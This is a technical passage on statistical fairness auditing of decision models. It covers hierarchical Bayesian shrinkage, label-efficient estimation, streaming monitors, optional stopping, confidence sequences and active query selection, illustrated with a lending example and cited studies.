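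Separate uniform priors are of little use here. If the lender approved 1 of 10 people in a group, the 95% credible interval would run from 0.02 to 0.41. A hierarchical model estimates the prior from all the groups together. Suppose the other groups' approval rates give a prior of Beta(23, 27), which has a mean of 0.46 and carries as much weight as 50 cases. The posterior mean for the group of ten is then 24/60, or 0.40, although its sample rate is 0.10. A group of 1,000 with 100 approvals has the same sample rate, but its posterior mean is 0.12. This pull towards a common value is called shrinkage. If the groups differed more from one another, the prior would carry less weight and the shrinkage would be weaker.

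Foulds and colleagues shrink each group towards its own prediction instead of a single average. Their model works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and has two levels:

predicted log-odds of a group = constant + one term for each of its attributes

actual log-odds of the group ~ Normal(predicted log-odds, σ)

The prediction for Black women, for example, draws on data about all Black people and all women. The model estimates σ, which controls how far groups typically depart from their predictions, from the data. The estimate for a group with many cases can move as far from its prediction as the data indicate, while the estimate for a group with five cases stays close to its prediction.

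To test the model, Foulds and colleagues drew samples of 1% of a dataset and compared the estimates with those from the full data. They measured differential fairness, the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. (A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to 0.22.) The average errors were:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Dirichlet prior, groups separate | 0.74 | 0.49 |
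| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

The hierarchical model was much more accurate than the sample rates on the census data, but its error of 0.34 was still larger than 0.22, the gap between a perfectly fair model and one at the limit of the 80% rule. The neural network did worse than the sample rates on both datasets, so a Bayesian method does not help if its model fits the data poorly. The reference value was the median of all the methods' estimates on the full data, which slightly favours methods that agree with the majority.

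Computing the measure for each posterior draw and taking the median sometimes gave an estimate that was far off. Averaging the rates first and computing the measure once came closer to the true value, probably because differential fairness uses the most extreme ratio, and random variation in the draws makes that ratio more extreme.

Shrinkage can hide the discrimination that an intersectional audit is meant to find. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, a classifier favours only black men and white women. An auditor with plenty of data on every group except black women would find that being black raises the chance of a favourable decision among men, and that being a woman raises it among white people. A model that adds these two effects predicts that black women almost always receive favourable decisions, when in fact they never do. With only a few cases of black women, the hierarchical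 estimate would stay near this prediction.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes a related objection. It accepts that hierarchical models may be more accurate than sample rates, but argues that they do not allow the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting the unshrunk interval next to the hierarchical one. If the two disagree, the auditor needs more cases from that group.

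Herlihy and colleagues get a similar effect without a prior. They fit a regression to the groups' sample results, including a term for every combination of attributes, and penalise large coefficients. The penalty introduces some bias but reduces the variance by more, as in the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks a set of averages towards a constant. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates than separate sample averages, especially for small groups, and outperformed an earlier Bayesian regression method.

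### Using cases without labels

Audits of accuracy and equal opportunity need true labels, which are often scarce. Ji and colleagues simulated an audit in which the smaller group made up 20% of the data and 20% of each group had positive labels. The model recognised 95% of the positives in one group and 90% in the other. The auditor needed at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating this 0.05 gap to within 0.01.

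They solve this by using the model's scores for unlabelled cases. A score is calibrated if it equals the true probability of a positive label, so that 90% of people with a score of 0.9 are positive. With calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor could estimate accuracy without labels. For three people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the model predicts positive, positive and negative, and the expected number of correct predictions is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.3.

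Real scores are often miscalibrated, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled cases to correct them. For a score s, the corrected odds of a positive label are

e^c · s^a / (1 − s)^b

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score stays the same. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.9 drops to 0.75, which would suit an overconfident model. Each group has its own a, b and c, because a model may be overconfident about one group and not another. The calibration model is hierarchical, so data from the other groups help estimate the shape of the curve for a group with few labels.

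The posterior for an accuracy gap then takes four steps:

1. Draw values of a, b and c for each group from their posterior, given the labelled cases.
2. Use them to compute the probability that the model's prediction is correct for each unlabelled case.
3. For each group, add these probabilities to the number of correct predictions among the labelled cases, and divide by the total number of cases.
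4. Subtract one group's accuracy from the other's.

Ji and colleagues repeated this for 800 draws. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, the computation took about 30 seconds on a desktop. For equal opportunity, the corrected scores estimate how many people in each group merit a favourable decision and how many of those receive one.

They tested the method on six datasets: census incomes (Adult), a Portuguese bank's telemarketing, German credit records, COMPAS records of reoffending and of violent reoffending, and promotion decisions from a US Supreme Court case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The test sets ranged from 40 to 13,730 cases. With gender, race or age as the protected attribute, this gave ten combinations, and they trained four types of classifier on each. They took the gap in the full test set as the true value. The table gives average errors in percentage points over 100 random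 sets of labels, for a small neural network:

| Gap | Labels | Sample rates | Uniform prior, labelled cases only | With unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Adult, gender | 10 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy, Adult, gender | 100 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy, Adult, gender | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy, bank, age | 10 | 15.9 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy, bank, age | 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
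| Equal opportunity, Adult, gender | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Equal opportunity, COMPAS, gender | 200 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Equal opportunity, German credit, gender | 200 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The uniform prior makes little difference once there are 100 labels, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the unlabelled cases. The improvement is greatest when labels are scarcest, but ten labels can hardly correct the scores, so the estimate relies mostly on a prior that assumes the scores are roughly calibrated. This assumption worked here because the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data as the test cases. It could fail for a lender whose scores are badly wrong for one group.

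Adding unlabelled cases does not remove errors in the correction. Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the expected gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. If each group's average calibration error is 0.02, the gap can be off by up to 0.04, even with a million unlabelled cases. This bias may explain why the method sometimes did worse than sample rates when labels were plentiful. With 1,000 labels and a random forest on the Adult data, its error in estimating the accuracy gap between men and women was 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for sample rates.

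The hierarchy made little difference in most tests but prevented some large errors. For one classifier on the COMPAS data, with ten labels, the average error was 13.7 points with the hierarchy and 19.1 without it.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) addresses the bias. In its simulations, the method of Ji and colleagues was the most precise when its assumptions held. When they did not, it substantially underestimated the gap in equal opportunity, and more labels did not remove the bias. Gao and Gronsbell's alternative, Infairness, also predicts the missing labels, but with a flexible regression that always includes the audited model's score and its yes-or-no decision. Fitting this regression makes the predicted number of positives match the actual number among the labelled cases, both overall and among those with a favourable decision, apart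 from a small penalty term. Equal opportunity depends on these two totals, so the estimate approaches the true gap as the number of labels grows, even if the regression has the wrong shape. The regression can also use information that the audited model did not have.

Infairness is a frequentist method whose intervals rely on large samples. Gao and Gronsbell applied it to a model that detects depression from hospital records, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Compared with using only the labelled patients, it reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, which is equivalent to needing 43.5% fewer labels for the same precision.

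Both methods assume that the labelled cases are a random sample. A lender's repayment records cover only approved applicants, so they would not meet this assumption without an adjustment for that selection.

### Monitoring a stream of decisions

*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) compares a Bayesian and a frequentist monitor built for the same task. Both update an interval for a fairness measure after each event in a sequence. The paper assumes that the events form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. In its lending example, an applicant arrives from one of two groups, the bank grants or refuses the loan, and the borrower repays or defaults. The gap in approval rates is the difference between the two groups' transition probabilities to "granted".

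The Bayesian monitor's prior covers all the transition probabilities. It gives each event a Dirichlet distribution over the events that may follow, and each observed transition adds one to the matching count, just as an approval adds one to u in the Beta distribution. The monitor calculates the posterior mean and variance of the fairness measure with exact formulas, so it needs no simulation. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality:

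posterior mean ± √(posterior variance / δ)

This interval is quick to compute but wide. With the lender's 2,000 applicants, uniform priors on the two approval rates and δ = 0.05, its radius is 0.099, more than twice the radius of the simulated credible interval.

The frequentist monitor pairs one decision from each group, takes their difference as a single observation between −1 and 1, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average. For the lender this gives an interval radius of 0.086, compared with 0.061 when all 2,000 decisions are treated as separate terms. The monitor recomputes the interval after every observation, but the guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an auditor cannot safely keep sampling until an interval crosses the tolerance.

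The stream contains no repayment labels for refused applicants, so for equal opportunity Henzinger and colleagues rewrite the rate with Bayes' rule:

Pr[granted | would repay] = Pr[repays | granted] · Pr[granted] / Pr[would repay]

A monitor can estimate both factors in the numerator from the stream, but the denominator has to come from elsewhere and is assumed to be known for each group. Suppose a bank grants loans to 50% of a group and 90% of these borrowers repay. If 60% of the whole group would repay, the approval rate among those who would repay is 0.75. If only 50% would, it is 0.90. A mistake in the assumed figure can therefore create or hide a gap between groups, and the monitor's interval does not account for this error.

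In experiments on a 2017 laptop, both monitors took less than a millisecond per update. The Bayesian monitor took 2.3 times as long as the frequentist one for demographic parity and 1.4 times as long for equal opportunity. For a longer formula, on the cost of college admission to qualified students, it took 3.4 times as long and stored 102 numbers instead of 46. The frequentist intervals centred on the true values. The Bayesian intervals varied greatly with the prior and often missed the true value. Henzinger and colleagues say this does not make the Bayesian intervals wrong, because they describe a belief that started from the given prior. Their sensitivity to the prior and frequent misses are still a serious drawback for an auditor who has to justify a finding to the bank.

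### Fairness across a map

In *B-Fair* (2026), Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues extend posterior inference to fairness between places. As an example, they examine whether drivers in areas of Chicago with more minority residents pay more for car insurance at the same risk. They use premiums that ProPublica and Consumer Reports collected for one standard safe driver.

The method compares pairs of records, each giving one insurer's premium in one postal area. For each pair, it multiplies three quantities: how similar the expected claims are after removing geographic patterns, how much the two areas differ in minority status, and how far the difference in premiums exceeds a tolerance. A pair counts only if the area with the higher minority value also has the higher premium. The measure is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the similarities.

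Jafta and colleagues modeled minority status as a smooth random surface over the city, which gives every location a probability of belonging to a mostly minority area. They drew 500 versions of this surface and of the adjusted claims from their posteriors, treating the two as independent, and computed the measure for each. They set a threshold of 0.00372 by randomly permuting the data. A single estimate gave 0.0037, just below the threshold. The posterior mean was 0.0040, with a 95% credible interval from 0.0039 to 0.0041, and all 500 draws exceeded the threshold. The estimated premium gap also rose, from $32.42 to $59.25.

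Jafta and colleagues conclude that accounting for uncertainty made an inconclusive result decisive. But uncertainty about the surface can raise this measure even when premiums are fair. Suppose two areas have the same estimated minority value but different premiums. With the single estimate, the measure is zero for this pair. In the random draws, their minority values differ slightly, and the measure counts the draws in which the more expensive area has the higher value without subtracting those in which it has the lower one, so the average is above zero. A threshold for the posterior mean has to include the same effect, so the 500 draws must be repeated for each permuted dataset. If the threshold of 0.00372 applies only to the single estimate, it is too low for the posterior mean, and the reported probability of 1.00 overstates the evidence.

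## When a Bayesian probability can be trusted

After 1,000 applicants from each group, the posterior probability that the lender breaks the rule is 0.91. VeriFair's failure probability of 0.05 is a limit on how often the procedure errs. Converting an error rate into a probability that a model is unfair requires knowing how common unfair models are. The Bayesian calculation takes this from the prior, so its result is reliable only if the prior is reasonable.

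### From an error rate to a probability of unfairness

Suppose that a share u of all audited models is unfair, and that a test gives the wrong verdict on any model with probability δ. Then

share of "fair" verdicts that are wrong = uδ / (uδ + (1 − u)(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.05, about 84% of the "fair" verdicts are wrong if 990 of 1,000 models are unfair. That share falls to 5% if half the models are unfair and to 0.05% if only 10 are. But when only 10 are unfair, about 84% of the "unfair" verdicts are wrong.

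Companies that test changes to a website face the same problem. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) consider a company where 30% of changes have a real effect. If its tests detect 85% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the others, about 12% of the effects it announces are not real.

Without an assumption about u, therefore, VeriFair's failure probability cannot be read as the chance that a program verified as fair is unfair. Bastani and colleagues' formal definition of soundness has a related flaw. It allows a "fair" verdict only if the program is fair with probability at least 1 − δ over the random samples. But the program's fairness does not depend on the samples, so this probability is either 0 or 1, and the definition, taken literally, forbids any mistake. Their proof does support the bound on the chance of a wrong verdict.

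At an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the informal reading is harmless, because fair programs would have to be as rare as one in 100 million for even 1% of the "fair" verdicts to be wrong.

Inconclusive audits widen the difference between the two kinds of error. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap between two groups' true positive rates. They built nominal 95% intervals in two ways by resampling the audit data, and counted a result as conclusive if the interval settled the question at a margin of half a percentage point:

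| Interval | Conclusive audits | Wrong | Wrong, of all audits | Wrong, of conclusive audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 81 | 3 | 0.15% | 3.7% |
| Basic bootstrap | 419 | 43 | 2.2% | 10.3% |

The last column applies to a regulator who sees only conclusive audits. The two intervals came from the same data and resamples and had the same width. They differed only in position, because the basic interval is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate. The simulated cases were selected, so these percentages illustrate the problem but do not estimate how common it is.

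An auditor could estimate u from past audits. Schultzberg and Frånberg describe the equivalent for website tests, which is to fit the prior to a company's earlier experiments, and they recommend using at least about 200. They also show that if the archive keeps only significant results, the estimated share of real effects approaches 100%, and adding more results selected the same way does not correct it. Published fairness audits probably have this selection bias, because an audit that finds discrimination is more likely to become public.

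### What the prior contributes

Suppose a model approves 6 of 20 people in a group. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 7/22, or 0.32, and the 95% credible interval runs from 0.15 to 0.52. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, which is equivalent to 100 earlier cases split evenly between approvals and denials, the mean is 56/120, or 0.47, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.56. The second interval is narrower and excludes the sample rate of 0.30. With 300 approvals among 1,000 people, the posterior means under the two priors are 0.30 and 0.32, so the choice of prior matters much less.

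The prior can still change the verdict, because a verdict depends on small differences. Independent uniform priors on the lender's two rates imply that 45% of lenders favour group A by more than 0.05, which few auditors would say they believe before seeing any data. If lenders' gaps instead typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 5% of lenders favour group A by more than 0.05. With this prior, the same 2,000 decisions give a probability of 0.54 that this lender breaks the rule, compared with 0.91 under the uniform priors. The auditor should therefore report the probability under several plausible priors. If the results differ this much, the data have not settled whether the lender breaks the rule.

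The prior also affects how often the interval contains the true rate. If the true rates of many groups follow the prior, 95% credible intervals contain 95% of them. For one particular true rate, the share of intervals that contain it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the true rate is 0.30 and the auditor samples 20 people, the interval from the Beta(50, 50) prior never contains it, because even with no approvals the interval starts at 0.33.

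Uniform priors do better but can still give wrong results. Ferrara and colleagues describe the credible intervals in their test for small groups as calibrated for any sample size. Consider a fair model that approves 1% of every group, and a group with 20 members in a very large sample. If the model approves even one of the 20, the interval for the group's approval rate starts at 1.2%, and the test flags the model as favouring the group. This happens in 18% of samples, although the nominal error rate is 5%. The intervals are calibrated on average over the uniform prior, under which approval rates near 1% are rare.

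### Early stopping

Many Bayesians argue that an auditor may look at the data as often as they like. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed sequence of decisions. A stopping rule based only on the decisions so far multiplies that probability by 1 if sampling stops there and by 0 if it continues. This factor is the same for every possible value of the true rate, so it cancels. The posterior after 1,000 cases is therefore the same whether the auditor planned 1,000 cases or stopped there because the result looked convincing.

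Posterior odds remain accurate on average over the prior, even when an auditor uses the data to decide when to stop. If the auditor stops when the odds of unfairness are K to 1, the probability that the accusation is false is 1/(K + 1), or about 9% at odds of 10 to 1. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) proves this for any stopping rule that uses only past and present data.

An average over lenders doesn't show what happens to a particular lender. Suppose a lender's gap is exactly 0.05, which the rule permits, and the auditor samples until the posterior probability of a violation exceeds 0.95. With uniform priors and large samples, this is practically the same as waiting for an ordinary one-sided test to reach the 5% level, so the auditor is certain to accuse the lender eventually. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated the equivalent rule for two website versions with no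 real difference, checking after every observation up to 5,000 per version. The rule declared a false winner in 30.3% of runs, exactly as often as repeated checks of an ordinary test.

Both results are correct. Under uniform priors, only about 2% of lenders have gaps within 0.01 of the tolerance, so most of the lenders that the auditor accuses are far above it, and few are accused falsely. But real lenders may cluster just below the tolerance, particularly if they adjust their models to pass the audit. The Bayesian average would then be taken over a population unlike the real one.

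de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested how much this matters. They simulated a comparison of two fertilisers, with sampling until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25 observations. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the calculated odds matched the actual ones. When they fixed the effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly off for a fixed sample size, and considerably too high on average when sampling stopped early. They conclude that only someone whose prior expresses real beliefs can ignore the stopping rule, whereas most people choose priors partly for convenience. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) likewise notes that stopping rules based on the data make Bayesian conclusions more sensitive to a wrong model.

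Even the average guarantee fails for some default priors. The cancellation requires that the prior not depend on the stopping rule, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) points out that several standard priors do depend on it. For example, Jeffreys' prior for an approval rate depends on whether the auditor plans to stop after a fixed number of cases or a fixed number of approvals.

### A test on wildlife records

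Biodiversity credit schemes pay landowners partly according to the variety of species that sensors record on their land. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* audits the labels on 33,403 sensor records from Kenya. The submitted labels imply a diversity equivalent to 8.16 equally common species, but the figure fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels.

The simulated auditor checked labels one at a time and used a hierarchical Bayesian model to predict the unchecked ones. From the 100th check onwards, the auditor computed a 95.5% credible interval for the diversity score after every 25 checks, and stopped once the interval's radius was at most 5% of its midpoint. The paper reports 100 runs with random sampling and 100 with sampling directed at the most informative records:

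| Sampling | Median checks | Interval correct at stopping | Every interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 250 | 96 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Random | 500 | 96 of 100 | 53 of 100 |

The intervals reached their nominal coverage when a run stopped, but those computed earlier in the run often missed the true value. A typical directed run computed 7 intervals and a typical random run 17, which probably explains why the random runs had more misses. The model may also contribute to the misses because it treats some estimated quantities as known.

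The intervals did well at stopping in large part because the stopping rule considered only their width. A fairness auditor who stops when the interval clears the tolerance is using its position, so the auditor is more likely to stop on a wrong interval. Under the worst possible rule, which stops the first time the interval is wrong, the intervals would have been right in only 71 and 53 runs.

However, the Bayesian method needed far fewer checks. The paper's own confidence sequence, which is valid under every stopping rule and does not rely on the Bayesian model, needed a median of 1,625 checks with directed sampling and 2,550 with random sampling.

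### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds between two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor equals the probability of the data averaged over a prior on unfair rates, divided by the same average for fair rates. For the lender with uniform priors, the data raise the odds of a violation from 0.82 to about 10, so the Bayes factor is about 12. Reporting it lets readers use their own prior odds. The Bayes factor still depends on how the prior spreads its weight within each hypothesis. For example, it is about 23 with the prior in which gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03.

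Suppose the hypothesis of fairness specifies a single distribution for the data. If that hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor against it behaves like a bettor's wealth in a fair game, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In the simulation by Schultzberg and Frånberg, stopping at a Bayes factor of 20 gave false winners in under 2% of runs. Detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations took about 500 observations per version, compared with 185 for the posterior rule that erred 30.3% of the time.

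The lender's rule permits many pairs of rates, and the protection can disappear for hypotheses of this kind. With uniform priors, a Bayes factor of 20 corresponds to a posterior probability of about 0.94, and repeated looks are certain to reach that level when the gap is exactly 0.05. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) finds a similar problem in standard Bayes factors for comparing two proportions. The expected value of these Bayes factors can exceed 1 even when the proportions are equal. The repaired likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem because its denominator uses the best-fitting fair rates instead of an average.

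### Dividing the prior by the posterior

An auditor can also obtain a valid confidence sequence directly from a Bayesian calculation. For each possible value p of a group rate, compute

R(p) = prior density at p / posterior density at p

and keep the values for which R(p) is below 1/α. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that these sets form a confidence sequence for any prior that gives some weight to every value.

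The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, R(p) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability if the rate is p. Each new decision therefore multiplies R(p) by

(probability that the posterior gave to this decision) / (its probability under p)

Suppose p is the true approval rate, and the posterior so far predicts an approval with probability r. The next decision multiplies R(p) by r/p with probability p and by (1 − r)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The average of this factor is r + (1 − r) = 1, however bad the prediction. R(p) is therefore a martingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The true rate therefore stays in the set at all sample sizes with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is frequentist and does not require anyone to believe the prior used in the calculation.

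R(p) is also the Bayes factor against the single value p, which is why the guarantee still holds here. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2022) constructs "support intervals" from Bayes factors in the same way and derives a bound on their coverage.

For group A, with 500 approvals among 1,000 cases, a uniform prior has density 1 everywhere. With α = 0.025 the auditor keeps every rate at which the posterior density exceeds 0.025, which gives a radius of about 0.059. The alternatives compare as follows, if the sample rate stays at 0.50:

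| Method, with α or δ = 0.025 | Radius at 1,000 cases | Cases for a radius of 0.015 | Valid under any stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible interval, uniform prior | 0.035 | 5,600 | no |
| Prior–posterior ratio, uniform prior | 0.059 | 18,600 | yes |
| Howard and colleagues, tuned with ρ = 314 | 0.067 | 11,950 | yes |
| Adaptive inequality, as in VeriFair | 0.080 | 29,500 | yes |

The ratio also gives a narrower interval when the variance is low. If the model approved 30 of 1,000 people, the interval would run from 0.013 to 0.057, a radius of 0.022, while the adaptive inequality would still give a radius of 0.080.

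A bad prior widens the intervals but does not make them wrong. With the Beta(50, 50) prior, which gives almost no weight to rates near 0.03, the same 30 approvals produce an interval from 0.001 to 0.157. By contrast, the 97.5% credible interval from that prior runs from 0.056 to 0.091 and excludes the sample rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior when the auditor has no idea of the true value.

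The method was developed for finite pools. Its posterior covers the number of approvals in the whole pool and shrinks to a single value once the auditor has queried everyone. This property would have resolved the likelihood-ratio audits that remained inconclusive after querying every eligible person. In one example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and 61 draws are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that green is the majority. On the Kenyan records, the method took a median of 4,021 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. Serfling's inequality requires 4,154 checks and allows only one look at the results.

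To test the lender's rule, the auditor can apply the ratio to both rates at once, using the product of two uniform priors, and accuse the lender when no pair of rates that the rule permits remains in the confidence sequence. If the sample rates stay at 0.50 and 0.42 and α = 0.05, the auditor needs about 13,200 cases per group to make the accusation, whereas the posterior probability of a violation passes 0.95 after about 1,500 per group. An auditor could reasonably use the posterior probability to decide whether to keep paying for queries, and wait for the confidence sequence before accusing the lender.

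## Choosing which cases to test

With random applicants, the lending auditor needs thousands of cases per group to reach a verdict that holds under any stopping rule. An auditor who chooses the cases may need far fewer. Knowing each applicant's region or income reduces the number a little, and knowing what kind of model the lender uses can reduce it greatly. In the latter case, the verdict is reliable only if the auditor is right about the kind of model.

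### Splitting the queries between groups

If the auditor queries n_A and n_B random members of the two groups, the estimated gap has the variance

p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

For a fixed total, this variance is smallest when each group's share of the queries is proportional to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The lender's rates of 0.50 and 0.42 have nearly the same standard deviation, so the best split of 2,000 queries is 1,006 and 994. With rates of 0.50 and 0.03, the best split would be 1,491 and 509, and the variance would be 19% lower than with an equal split. The auditor doesn't know the rates in advance, but an equal split is a safe default because its variance is never more than twice the minimum.

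If group B makes up 2% of applicants, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.079 when 2,000 cases are drawn in proportion to the population, compared with 0.022 when they are split equally between the groups.

Stratified sampling can also divide each group into smaller parts, called strata, for example by income, and draw a set number of people from each. Suppose half of group A has a high income and an approval rate of 0.9, and the other half has a low income and a rate of 0.1. A random sample may by chance contain too many high-income applicants. If the auditor draws exactly half the sample from each stratum, this source of error disappears, and the variance per case falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The same precision then takes 64% fewer cases. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance, so the auditor needs a bound that does in order to benefit.

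### Correcting for uneven sampling

Drawing some people more often than others biases an unweighted average. Suppose half of group A lives in cities and has an approval rate of 0.7, and the other half lives in rural areas and has a rate of 0.3. The group's approval rate is 0.50. If 80% of the auditor's cases come from cities, the expected sample rate is 0.62.

The auditor can correct this by multiplying each decision by a weight:

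w(x) = (probability of x in the population) / (probability that the auditor draws x)

City applicants get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and country applicants 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The expected weighted average is 0.8 · 0.625 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 2.5 · 0.3, which is 0.50 again. Weighting cannot correct for leaving out people whom the auditor has no chance of drawing.

The correction removes the bias but usually increases the variance, because a few cases with large weights strongly affect the estimate. Here the variance per case rises from 0.25 to 0.34, so the same precision takes 38% more cases. But Hoeffding's inequality requires 6.25 times as many cases, because it depends on the range of the outcomes, and the weighted outcomes range from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1.

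Chugg and colleagues build these weights into their betting test, in which a bettor's profit is evidence of unfairness. Each round multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λL(w_A · Y_A − w_B · Y_B), where L = 1/(2 · largest possible weight)

The factor L keeps wealth from becoming negative. The auditor may change the sampling probabilities after every round, even based on earlier results, as long as the next draw is random with known probabilities. The auditor can therefore sample interesting cases more often without losing the guarantee.

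Chugg and colleagues say that weighting increases the number of pairs needed by a factor of roughly 1/L, but their bound on the expected number grows by a factor of about 1/L². With a largest weight of 5, L is 0.1 and the bound grows a hundredfold. Part of this increase is avoidable because the two weighted decisions are never negative. Their difference therefore cannot exceed the larger of them, so L could be twice as large.

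Uneven sampling increases the number of cases needed by less than the bound. In the experiment on insurance data, the auditor first drew one of four regions and then a random person from it. The most uneven of three policies took 70% of cases from the southwest and 5% from the northeast, and the test took longer than with uniform sampling. If each region held a quarter of the population, the northeast would have a weight of 5. In the lender example, a bettor who uses the best fixed stake to test for exact equality would then need about 1,700 pairs instead of 470, assuming that approval rates do not vary by region.

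Computing the weights also requires knowing how common each type of applicant is in the population. If the auditor only has estimates, Chugg and colleagues divide one group's weighted decisions by the largest possible ratio of estimate to true value, and the other's by the smallest. Like their test with a tolerance, this is valid only for stakes of zero or more. Suppose the estimates may be off by 5% either way but happen to be correct. The lender's apparent gap then shrinks from 0.08 to 0.50/1.05 − 0.42/0.95, or 0.034. With a possible error of 10%, the apparent gap falls below zero, and the test would never detect the actual gap.

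### Querying where possible models disagree

Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some cut-off, but does not know what it is. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 in group A and from 0 to about 862 in group B. A cut-off of 500 then produces the lender's approval rates of 0.50 and 0.42, and any cut-off c up to 862 produces a gap of 0.00016c.

The auditor queries applicants with scores of 500, 250 and 375. The model approves the first and refuses the other two, so the cut-off is between 375 and 500, and the gap is between 0.06 and 0.08. After three queries, the auditor has shown that the lender breaks the rule, with zero failure probability.

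Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, extend this idea to any finite class of models, assuming that the auditor knows the class and the distribution of applicants. The auditor keeps a version space, which is the set of models consistent with every answer so far, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the largest and smallest fairness gap among the models in the version space.
2. If they differ by at most 2ε, return the midpoint, which must be within ε of the true gap.
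3. Otherwise, query a case on which the remaining models disagree, and remove those that the answer contradicts.

To choose the case in step 3, the auditor considers how many queries a version space V may still need:

Cost(V) = 0 if its gaps differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over cases x of (max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x)) otherwise

The best case to test next is the one that leaves the fewest further queries needed if the model gives the less helpful answer. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case than one that follows this rule. However, under standard assumptions, even roughly approximating the number of further queries is computationally intractable.

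The practical version combines a learning algorithm with a search for small test sets. The learner proposes a model, and the auditor looks for a few cases that would settle the gap if the proposal were right, because all models that agree with it on those cases have gaps within 2ε of one another. The auditor then queries the lender's model on these cases. If every answer matches the proposal, the audit ends; otherwise, the learner revises its proposal. A learner that predicts by majority vote of the remaining models revises at most log₂ N times when there are N models to start with, or about 20 times for a million models. The total number of queries is within logarithmic factors of the optimum.

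Two upper bounds show how the cost of the optimal method depends on the class, where |H| is the number of models in it:

Cost ≤ constant · ln|H| / ε²

Cost ≤ constant · θ · ln|H| · ln(1/ε)

The first result holds because a random sample of this size has a good chance of giving accurate estimates for every model in the class at once, so at least one such list of cases must exist, and the auditor can use it. In the second result, θ is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the population nearly correct models still disagree on. If θ is small, the auditor can halve the radius with a few more queries, whereas random sampling would require a sample four times as large.

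### A model altered after the audit

A lender could pass an audit and then change its model. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true gap for every model in the class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. Their method has this property because it stops only when all the models consistent with the answers have similar gaps. The auditor can later repeat the queries to check that the answers have not changed.

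Random sampling offers no such protection. Suppose the lender's audit pool holds 2,000 members of each group, and the auditor has queried 1,000 of each. The lender could switch to a model that gives the same answers for those people but approves all the remaining members of group A and refuses all the remaining members of group B. The approval rates in the pool would become 0.75 and 0.21, a gap of 0.54, but repeating the audit's queries would still give an estimated gap of 0.08.

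The protection requires many queries if the lender can choose from many models. If any pattern of decisions is possible, the lender can change every decision the auditor has not seen. Assuming groups of equal size, the auditor would have to query 97% of the pool to keep the gap within 0.03 of the estimate.

### How much a known class saves

Yan and Zhang give a method for linear models with normally distributed features. These models approve applicants whose weighted sum of d features exceeds a cut-off. Because the features are normally distributed, a group's approval rate depends only on how many standard deviations the cut-off lies from the group's average sum. The auditor finds this distance by varying one feature at a time and searching for the point where the decision flips, much as in the credit-score example. This takes on the order of d · ln(d/ε) queries. The queries use artificial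 applicants, some with extreme values, so the method assumes that the model stays linear even for applicants unlike any real one.

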